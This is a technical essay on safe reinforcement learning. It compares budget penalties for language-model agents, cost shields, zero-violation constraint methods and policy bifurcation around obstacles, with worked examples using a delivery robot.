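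The training algorithm, Dr. GRPO, collects eight runs of the same task with the same budget. It makes the actions in a run more probable if the run's return is above the group's average, and less probable if it is below. Suppose two runs succeed within budget, two fail within budget and four overspend. Their returns relative to the average are:

| | Success within budget | Failure within budget | Overspent |
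|---|---|---|---|
| Zero gate | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| −1 gate | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

Under the −1 gate, the agent learns to repeat runs that failed within budget. This fits Lamb and colleagues' suggested explanation for the gate's results, that the harsh penalty may make the agent hesitate near the budget and give up some successes to avoid overspending. If every run in a group either succeeded within budget or overspent, the −1 gate would only double the differences that the zero gate produces.

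When all eight runs in a group overspend, the gates give them equal returns, so the group provides no learning signal and the pipeline drops it. Such groups are most likely at tight budgets early in training. A gradual penalty still ranks the runs in them. Under the linear penalty, for example, a failed run that spent 110% of its budget scores −0.05 and one that spent 150% scores −0.25.

The learned step has the same weakness, and its penalty weight also starts at zero. If the larger model overspends on half of its runs at some budget, each update that includes this budget raises the weight by $0.06 \times (0.5 - 0.05) = 0.027$. The weight then needs about 37 such updates to reach 1, and training lasts only 120 updates. Adding the linear penalty gives the agent some reason to avoid overspending from the first update.

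### What the comparison found

The main measure is the share of test runs that succeed within budget. Lamb and colleagues used it to compare the methods in three ways, each averaged over eight settings: two model sizes, each with three kinds of budget in AppWorld and one in BabyAI. The first column below shows how often each method had the highest success rate at a given budget, with ties counting for every tied method. The second shows how often the method came within two percentage points of the highest rate, and the third shows its average gap to that rate.

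| Method | Highest | Within 2 points | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned step plus linear | 10.8% | 38.8% | 2.92 |
| Zero gate | 12.4% | 39.8% | 3.33 |
| Linear from the start | 11.6% | 39.3% | 3.75 |
| Sigmoid penalty | 20.1% | 36.9% | 3.82 |
| Sigmoid from the start | 14.0% | 39.2% | 4.31 |
| Exponential decay | 7.8% | 22.9% | 4.32 |
| −1 gate | 16.1% | 26.0% | 6.00 |
| Learned step | 3.1% | 26.0% | 7.46 |
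| Cutoff in training | 6.6% | 20.5% | 7.56 |
| Linear penalty | 3.1% | 6.5% | 14.01 |

These results give little support to the idea that a smoother penalty is better in itself. The zero gate has a smaller average gap than the sigmoid despite its abrupt edge, and the linear penalty comes last even though it has no jump. Lamb and colleagues find the zero gate's strong result surprising, but its return is what the test measures (1 for a success within budget and 0 for anything else). The other rewards can beat it only by making that goal easier to learn.

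The linear penalty and the version that starts from the first action have the same slope beyond the budget, so they rank runs that all exceed the budget in the same way. The early version also penalises spending within the budget, and its average gap is 3.75 points instead of 14.01. An early penalty therefore seems to help when the penalty beyond the budget is weak, perhaps because the agent learns to finish with some budget left. It helps much less when the later penalty is already strong. For example, the sigmoid that starts at the budget did slightly better than the one that starts earlier, although it is also steeper beyond the budget.

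Most of these comparisons use one training seed, so the small differences near the top of the table may well be noise. Lamb and colleagues repeated training with two more seeds for each of the sigmoid and linear penalties, using the larger model with step budgets in AppWorld. At intermediate budgets, the three linear runs differed by about ten points and the sigmoid runs by a few. The sigmoid was generally ahead except at the loosest budgets, so its lead over the linear penalty is more credible than the 0.9-point difference between the sigmoid and the mixture.

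The −1 gate generally had the highest compliance, meaning the share of runs that end within budget when nothing cuts them off. This comparison comes from a set of curves, with no overall average. The gate generally kept its lead on harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps and remained among the most compliant methods on ASTRA, a separate set of personal-assistant tasks.

Agents trained with either gate generally exceeded the budget by comparatively little when they exceeded it at all, even though further spending brought no further penalty once they had passed it. They may have learned to plan for the whole budget and then narrowly exceeded it.

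Training with the cutoff did worse than training with the zero gate. The average gap was 7.56 points with the cutoff and 3.33 with the gate. Both withhold the reward for success once the agent has spent its budget, but the gate lets the run finish, so the agent can learn from what it did after overspending. The cutoff leaves those actions out of the training data, though it makes training faster because the runs are shorter.

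Seeing the budget was not enough to make the agents keep to it when their reward did not depend on it. The untrained models received the same messages about their remaining budget, but with 36 steps the larger one succeeded within budget on only 37% of runs and the smaller one on 19%. The agents trained on success alone did better but still complied poorly with the budget.

The agents also adapted gradually to different budgets, even under the zero gate. A block of code uses one step however many app calls it contains, so an agent can save steps by grouping its calls. Agents trained with the zero gate, the sigmoid or the mixture made about 1.9 calls per step with a budget of 10 steps and about 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. Agents trained on success alone made about one call per step at every budget. These figures are averages over whole runs, so a sudden change in the last few steps would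 not show up. The prompts also included advice to group calls, and Lamb and colleagues did not test how much of the effect came from that advice.

All of these budgets limit spending rather than harm. An agent that generates 1% too many tokens wastes a little money, and extra spending generally makes success more likely. The agent also knows exactly what a step costs and can stop spending by ending the run. A delivery robot can't predict near-collisions as precisely, and stopping in the middle of a street may not prevent another one. The results show how agents learn from different penalties, but not which penalty suits a budget for harm. No method complied perfectly, and Lamb and colleagues write that a strict budget still needs a cutoff at deployment.

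### Weighing actions by the remaining budget

A designer can also leave the reward alone and adjust the agent's choices after training. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that adapt to a new task by reading a record of their earlier episodes, without any change to their parameters. At each step, four cost critics predict the cost still to come if the agent takes a given action. The method keeps the highest prediction, $\hat Q_c(a)$, and multiplies the action's probability by

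$$\exp\!\left(-\beta\,[\hat Q_c(a) - b]_+\right),$$

where $b$ is the remaining budget. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. An action that fits within the remaining budget keeps its full weight, and the others lose weight according to how far they would exceed it. Kwon and colleagues call this rule a barrier, although its exponent is a ramp, not the logarithmic barrier described earlier. Their hard version removes every action that doesn't fit. If none fits, it takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

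Suppose the delivery robot is equally likely to choose any of three actions, with predicted future costs of 2, 4 and 8. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the action with cost 4 depends on the remaining budget as follows. The last row shows a plain cost penalty, $\exp(-\beta\hat Q_c(a))$, which ignores the budget.

| Remaining budget | 3 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
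| Barrier | 27% | 47% | 49% | 33% |
| Plain cost penalty | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

With the hard filter, the probability of taking the action jumps when the remaining budget passes 4, so a small error in the predicted cost can decide whether the action is available. With the barrier, the probability changes by only two percentage points there. With the plain penalty, it never jumps, but the agent is as cautious with a budget of 10 as with 3.

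Kwon and colleagues compared the barrier with the plain penalty in SafeDarkRoom, a grid world where the agent sees only its own position and has to discover the goal and the hazards from experience. They trained one model with each rule at $\beta = 1$, then varied $\beta$ without retraining.

| $\beta$ | Barrier, return | Barrier, cost | Plain penalty, return | Plain penalty, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
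| 1 | 0.769 | 1.750 | 0.633 | 1.833 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 1.489 | 0.590 | 1.633 |
| 5 | 0.382 | 1.057 | 0.434 | 1.379 |
| 10 | 0.218 | 0.948 | 0.128 | 0.859 |

At $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the barrier has a higher return and a lower cost than the plain penalty. At 5 both its return and cost are lower, and at 10 both are higher. The same $\beta$ doesn't make the two rules equally strict, so it is fairer to compare them at equal cost. Linear interpolation between the plain penalty's results gives it a return of about 0.50 at a cost of 1.489, compared with 0.593 for the barrier, and about 0.24 at a cost of 1.057, compared with 0.382. The barrier has the higher return at each of the four costs it reached in the table, which suggests that using the remaining budget helps. But the results come from one small environment and have no error bars.

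The hard and soft versions performed similarly in most of the five environments tested. In SafeDarkRoom, the hard filter cut cost slightly and lost a little return. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the hard filter raised both return and cost. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to prediction error, which was largest on HalfCheetah, since a small error can move an action across a hard threshold. In about a fifth of HalfCheetah decisions, no sampled action passed the test, even with some budget left.

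The practical version is looser than the formula because it multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment, before comparing it with the predicted cost. The main theorem omits this multiplier and bounds only how much the margin can shrink in one step, so it doesn't prove that the agent will stay within budget.

### From a remaining budget to a limit on each step

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining steps. With $b_t$ left and $T - t$ steps to go, the limit on the next action's cost is

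$$\tau_t = \frac{b_t}{T-t}\; g_t.$$

The formula leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the policy proposes an action with a cost above $\tau_t$, the shield replaces it with a safer one.

The rule suits costs that come in small amounts, such as a risk score based on the distance to other vehicles. If the delivery robot had a budget of 25 for a run of 1,000 steps, its first limit would be 0.025 per step in light traffic, where $g_t = 1$. A single near-collision, with a cost of 1, would far exceed that limit. If the robot had used 5 of its budget after 500 steps, the limit would rise to $20/500 = 0.04$.

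The formula implies that a working shield doesn't get stricter as cost accumulates, although Tomashevskiy says it does. Each permitted action uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget, so the share for each later step can't shrink. If the robot still had 20 left with 10 steps to go, the limit would be 2 per step, and the shield would allow a near-collision at every step. Only the traffic factor, or an action that costs more than the shield allowed, can make it stricter. For the same reason, the total stays within budget, provided that an action with a low enough cost is always available and the shield predicts costs correctly.

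The limit itself moves gradually during a run, except for sudden changes in traffic, but the decision at each step is still a switch.

In four driving simulations with varying traffic, the shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The baseline was the same trained policy without a shield, so most of the gain may come from having any shield. Comparing it with a shield that has a fixed limit per step would better test whether tracking the budget helps.

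### Choosing the budget at test time

An agent that takes the budget as an input can follow a new limit without retraining. Multiplier methods usually can't, because they adjust the multiplier to one fixed limit during training. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for agents that learn from recorded runs. At each step, its policy receives one target for the reward it should still earn and another for the cost it may still incur, and the designer can change both at deployment. Critics for reward and cost then pick the action with the highest predicted reward among those that fit the cost limit. This is a hard filter like the one above.

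Users may set reward and cost targets that no run can meet together, such as a reward of 20 at a cost of at most 1 in the three-route case. Hu and colleagues add training examples that pair such targets with the highest-reward recorded run that stays within the cost target. Here that would be route A, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 0, so the agent learns to give up reward rather than break the cost limit. They report that the policy adapts to new limits without further training.

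The agents that Lamb and colleagues trained also handled budgets they had not seen in training. For the larger model, budgets ranged from 10 to 29 steps in training and from 4 to 36 in testing, and the stronger methods kept their advantage across the test range. The BabyAI experiments did not test this, because they used the same budgets for training and testing.

Kwon and colleagues' shield kept average cost within budget for most of the budgets they tested. It failed mainly at budgets near zero, where even a small prediction error can use up the whole budget. Average cost also rose over long deployments. On a task where a point robot has to find a hidden goal, it went from 1.7 per episode at the 20th episode to 11.5 at the 100th, although the budget was reset before each episode. The policy had trained on histories of about 20 episodes.

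## When is an abrupt change the safer one?

An abrupt change is safer when two different actions are safe but all the actions between them are dangerous. A hard limit is the right choice when no amount of harm is acceptable. Training can still be gradual in both cases.

### Left or right of an obstacle

Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of the pavement, straight ahead of the delivery robot. If the robot starts to the left or right of the centre line, its shortest safe route passes the bollard on that same side. If the steering changes smoothly with the robot's position, the route also shifts smoothly from one side to the other as the starting point moves, so the robot hits the bollard from some starting point in between.

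In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) use the term "policy bifurcation" for an action that has to change abruptly as the state changes. They say they were the first to identify the mechanism, but that is true at most within safe reinforcement learning. Sontag's 1999 control theory survey, *Stability and Stabilization*, had already described a dog that wants to reach a cat behind an obstacle. At some position, the dog's choice between left and right has to be discontinuous.

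### The topological argument

The proof follows closed loops of states. Zou and colleagues call a set contractible if every loop in it can shrink to a point without touching the obstacle. Suppose robots are released at the same moment from every point on a ring around the bollard, all heading for the same doorstep.

1. Small changes in the state cause only small changes in the action and the motion. Robots that start close together are therefore still close together after any fixed time.
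2. The robots therefore form a closed loop at every moment.
3. No robot touches the bollard, so the loop never crosses it.
4. At the end, every robot is at the doorstep. There is no bollard there, so the loop can shrink to a point.
5. The whole movement has now shrunk a loop around the bollard to a point without crossing it. This is impossible, just as a rubber band lying flat around a post can't slide off sideways.

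Therefore, if the policy is continuous, some robot hits the bollard or doesn't arrive in time. Letting the policy depend on time doesn't help, because if it varies smoothly with both time and position, robots that start close together still stay close together.

The stronger of the two theorems requires starting points that surround the obstacle. This condition is realistic for a robot that returns to its depot from all directions. But if all the starting points lie on a line across the pavement, a safe continuous policy can exist, because the robot could always pass on the left.

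The other theorem shows that if the best routes pass on both sides of the bollard, no continuous policy can produce all of them. A policy that always passes on the left is safe but wasteful. If the robot needs to be 0.5 metres from the centre line to clear the bollard and starts 0.4 metres to the right of it, it has to move only 0.1 metres sideways to pass on the right, but 0.9 metres to pass on the left.

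### How often would a continuous policy crash?

Ordinary tests can miss the problem because few starting positions lead to a crash. Suppose the robot reaches the bollard after 3 seconds and moves away from the centre line at a speed of $k$ times its distance from the line. A starting offset of $y_0$ then grows to $y_0e^{3k}$, so the robot crashes if it starts within $0.5e^{-3k}$ metres of the centre. This distance shrinks as the policy gets steeper (larger $k$) but never reaches zero. It is 2.5 centimetres for $k=1$ and 1.2 millimetres for $k=2$. If starts are spread evenly over a pavement two metres wide, the robot crashes on about one run in 40 for $k=1$ and one in 800 for $k=2$.

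Zou and colleagues' experiments follow this pattern. In their Bypass task, a simulated car must get round a stationary obstacle and return to its path. In Encounter, another vehicle approaches from the left at constant speed, and the car can either accelerate to pass ahead of it or brake to let it through. Zou and colleagues compared their algorithm, MUPO, with SAC and DSAC, two standard algorithms that train continuous policies. MUPO and DSAC earned similar rewards, and with random starts both appeared safe.

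The difference appeared when they started the car in Bypass at +0.01, 0 and −0.01 metres from the centre. MUPO's steering switched between left and right, while DSAC's changed smoothly and the car crashed. In Encounter, the continuous policies likewise chose accelerations between those needed to pass and to yield. Zou and colleagues also tested a mobile robot driving at 0.3 metres per second towards a square obstacle. With the continuous policy, the robot avoided the obstacle when it started to either side but hit it when it started in the centre. The bifurcated policy avoided it from every start they tried. They don't report how many runs they made.

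The trained continuous policies were unsafe near the centre, but these results don't rule out a safe continuous policy. In Bypass, the starts lie across a road, so a policy that always passes on the same side could be safe if the road is wide enough.

MUPO's network outputs two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions over actions and a probability for each. Training adjusts all of these by gradient steps. At deployment, the car takes the mean of the more probable distribution, so its action can jump when the two probabilities cross. Limiting how steeply the network's outputs can change encourages the jump to come from switching distributions rather than from a very steep curve.

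If a robot chooses a side afresh at every moment and its position sensor is off by a centimetre in either direction, it might alternate between left and right near the centre and make little progress towards either side. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, 2021) uses a controller that switches between heading for the target and avoiding the obstacle, with overlapping regions (hysteresis) that prevent endless rapid switching. A robot with such a rule keeps to its chosen side despite small errors. *Hybrid Feedback for Affine Nonlinear Systems with Application to Global Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) likewise stores the current mode in a logical variable. Without such a variable, a continuous controller that depends only on position leaves at least one point per obstacle where the robot can get stuck.

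### Can randomness replace the jump?

Later work on robot policies suggests that randomness helps but is not always enough. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tests an agent that starts midway between several goals. When the policy is a single Gaussian over actions, training averages movements towards opposite goals, and the agent barely moves. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise, reaches the different goals.

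A single Gaussian can still produce two routes if the randomness acts over many steps. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) gives an example in which small random deviations from the same start grow until the paths separate around an obstacle. All 128 simulated runs pass it on one side or the other. The poor result in the multi-goal test is therefore probably due to how the policy was trained, not to what a Gaussian can represent. But Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so some chance of a collision remains.

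In *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization*, stopping between the goals earns little reward but is not forbidden. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) considers policies that turn random noise into actions through a continuous function, in cases where unsafe actions separate two groups of safe ones. If such a policy sometimes chooses from each group, it must also have some probability of choosing an unsafe action between them. That probability is larger when the gap is wider or the function is smoother. The policy can avoid this by dropping one group, which is equivalent to always passing on the left.

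Neural networks may still be able to come close to a policy with jumps. *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk--Reward Optimization* (2026) notes that constraints can produce threshold or bang-bang rules even in small models. Its convergence analysis allows for jumps as long as the best policy has zero probability of landing exactly on one when it acts. That is reassuring when only the average result matters, but a hard constraint also covers the rare starts in the strip near the centre.

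### Why a positive limit can be the wrong target

Wagner and colleagues accept a positive limit on average cost for harms such as battery use or wear, but object to one when a single violation is a catastrophe. Suppose the delivery robot's cost counts actual collisions with pedestrians, and the limit is 0.01 per run. Because the best permitted policy usually lies on the limit, good training will tend to produce a policy that reaches it. A fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day would then hit ten people a day while staying within the limit.

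Their second objection is that a positive limit often serves to help the algorithm learn. The level of violation needed for learning varies from about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks to well below 1 on the speed tasks. A designer who picks the limit that gives the best training results is tuning the algorithm, not stating how much harm is acceptable.

A limit of zero is difficult for existing methods, though. A plain multiplier can never fall, because the cost can never be below the limit. If the multiplier starts too low, the policy may stay unsafe for a long time, and once it is too high, it stays too high. CPO spends much of its training on updates that only cut cost.

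### Demanding a share of the possible improvement

SB-TRPO avoids such updates by requiring only a fraction $\beta$ of the largest possible cost reduction. If $c_k^*$ is the lowest cost within the permitted change from policy $\pi_k$, the next policy maximises reward subject to

$$J_c(\pi) \le J_c(\pi_k) - \beta\,\bigl(J_c(\pi_k) - c_k^*\bigr).$$

The main experiments use $\beta=0.75$. With $\beta=1$, the rule reduces to CPO. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, exact updates with $\beta$ between 0 and 1 converge to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

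The practical version computes one step that only raises reward and another that only cuts cost, then blends them. The two-parameter example from the discussion of hard switches, with $g_r=(1,0)$ and $g_c=(1.8,-2.4)$, shows the effect. If no step may be longer than 1, the first-order changes are:

| Update | Change in reward | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward step only | +1 | +1.8 |
| Cost step only | −0.6 | −3 |
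| SB-TRPO's blend | −0.35 | −2.25 |
| Exact solution of the same problem | +0.08 | −2.25 |

The blend achieves the required 75% of the largest cost reduction and loses less reward than the pure cost step. The exact solution would have gained a little reward, but Wagner and colleagues don't compute it because the calculation is numerically fragile for large networks. Their guarantee that reward won't fall applies only when the cost-cutting step doesn't lower reward.

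The blend isn't fully gradual either. Its weight on the cost step, 0.84 here, depends on the angle between the gradients, not on how much cost remains. When a batch contains no violations, the estimated cost gradient is zero and the update uses only the reward. This may be why, on the Car Circle task, policies that had almost eliminated cost sometimes became unsafe again temporarily. Wagner and colleagues attribute these relapses to the lack of a measure of distance from unsafe states.

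### Results with a limit of zero

Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and 20 million steps per run. The other methods had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero. The numbers in brackets are the share of episodes without a violation.

| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | TRPO with a multiplier |
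|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5 (99%) | 0.96 (99%) | 11 (81%) |
| Point Push | 0.33 (79%) | −1.2 (77%) | −0.49 (78%) |
| Car Push | 0.38 (71%) | −1.3 (93%) | −0.19 (89%) |
| Point Goal | 1.6 (68%) | −1.3 (86%) | 0.09 (79%) |
| Car Goal | 1.4 (66%) | −0.73 (82%) | 0.23 (75%) |
| Hopper Velocity | 860 (100%) | 880 (100%) | 72 (60%) |
| Swimmer Velocity | 48 (98%) | −3.8 (99%) | 1.3 (33%) |

SB-TRPO is the only one of these three methods with a positive reward on every task. However, CPO is clearly safer on Car Push, Point Goal and Car Goal, where its reward is negative. In videos of Car Goal, CPO avoids the hazardous area. If no violation is acceptable, none of the three is safe enough on the push and goal navigation tasks. Wagner and colleagues suspect that rare cost signals and noisy gradients limit all the methods, and they recommend additional safeguards at deployment.

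On Point Goal, SB-TRPO's average cost is 18, which would satisfy the usual limit of 25. But about a third of the episodes contain a violation, and those episodes average roughly 56 unsafe steps each.

Wagner and colleagues also gave four of the other methods a limit of 15. On Swimmer Velocity, CPO's share of episodes without a violation fell from 99% to 0.1%, because the policy could now incur some cost in every episode and stay within the limit. On Car Circle, the share fell from 99% to 54%, but the looser limit helped CPO learn the task, raising its reward from 0.96 to 8.3 even with unsafe episodes counted as zero. This result doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that on the easier tasks, including Car Circle, the looser limit reduced safety without substantially improving reward.

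### Safety at every step, including the first

SB-TRPO concerns the finished policy, and Wagner and colleagues assume that violations during training happen in simulation. A robot that learns on a real street, however, needs protection from its first run. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) require the cost of every step to stay below a known ceiling throughout learning.

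They count an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a step whose cost is above the ceiling, and a state as unsafe if all its actions are. An action can stay within the ceiling now and still lead to an unsafe state. Suppose the robot enters a narrow alley where it can't stop or turn before the exit, and pedestrians may be standing at the far end. Entering causes no collision, but every action there might. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step, removing actions that could lead to states it can't confirm as safe. It adds an allowance for uncertainty to each cost estimate. This allowance shrinks as the robot gathers data, so more actions become available.

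This amounts to a hard switch for each action, and it needs strong assumptions. The robot must start with one set of behaviour known to be safe, because it has no other protection in the first episode. It must also know which states can follow each action, though not how likely they are. Under these and some linearity assumptions, the total reward lost over $K$ episodes grows roughly like $\sqrt{K}$, so the average loss per episode shrinks as training continues.

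### When the limit itself is uncertain

A hard limit is harder to defend if nobody knows exactly where it should be. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the example of a self-driving car that enters a country with different traffic laws. Their agent receives noisy readings of the limit as it acts, averages the recent ones, and calculates an error bound $\zeta$. In terms of a cost limit with an estimate $\hat d$, the choices are:

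| Threshold | Limit used | With $\hat d=25$ and $\zeta=4$ | After four times as many readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | $\hat d-\zeta$ | 21 | 23 |
| Optimistic | $\hat d+\zeta$ | 29 | 27 |

The pessimistic threshold reduces violations but may result in less reward, while the optimistic one encourages exploration. Both stay fixed within each update. The pessimistic threshold is the natural choice for a safety requirement, because uncertainty then tightens the limit instead of allowing a violation.

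A pessimistic threshold can be very cautious at first. With one constraint, 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, the formula for $\zeta$ gives a value below the trivial maximum of 10 only after more than 82 readings for the same state, action and step. The value falls to 1 after about 8,200. Until then, there may be no policy that meets the pessimistic threshold, although the theory assumes that one exists.

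Zuo and He prove that both the total lost reward and the total violation grow roughly like $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ episodes. This guarantee is weaker than a hard constraint, because the total violation can keep growing even as its average per episode shrinks, and their definition lets episodes well within the limit offset episodes beyond it. The agent also needs readings of the limit, which might not be available to a car on an unfamiliar road.

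### Smoothing the signal, the limit or the policy

To avoid abrupt behaviour, a designer can smooth the training signal so that updates shift gradually between reward and cost. Softening the limit is different because it allows the finished policy to cause more harm. Smoothing the final policy makes the robot act similarly in similar states, but does not directly change the updates or the amount of harm allowed.

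The bollard shows that the training signal can be smooth without the other two. Suppose the robot can go left, right or straight on, where straight on means a collision, and the limit is zero collisions. In training it chooses at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with its position. The expected cost is the probability of going straight on, so it changes smoothly as training adjusts the network, and a continuous weight can balance it against reward. After training, the robot always takes the most probable action:

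| Start | Left | Straight on | Right | Action after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm left of centre | 50% | 1% | 49% | Left |
| 1 cm right of centre | 49% | 1% | 50% | Right |

The probabilities hardly differ between the two starts, but the final actions are opposite. The limit was zero throughout, and the random policy would still break it on 1% of runs, so the jump makes the robot safe in this example.

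Raising the limit to 0.01 would instead allow those collisions. Smoothing the final policy would be worse. If left and right are steering angles of +0.3 and −0.3 radians, the probability-weighted average of the three actions from the first start is 0.003 radians, which steers the robot almost straight into the bollard.

MUPO comes close to this example because Zou and colleagues train smooth probabilities, keep a hard constraint and let the final action jump. But they also subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at every step that violates the constraint, so part of their training signal jumps too. Such a jump isn't always a disadvantage, since the −1 gate generally kept language model agents within budget most reliably.

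Whether an abrupt final policy is safer depends on whether the actions between the safe ones are also safe. When a pedestrian is ahead, the robot can slow down gradually as the distance shrinks, provided it starts early enough to stop in time. Intermediate speeds are then safe, so a sudden stop has no advantage.
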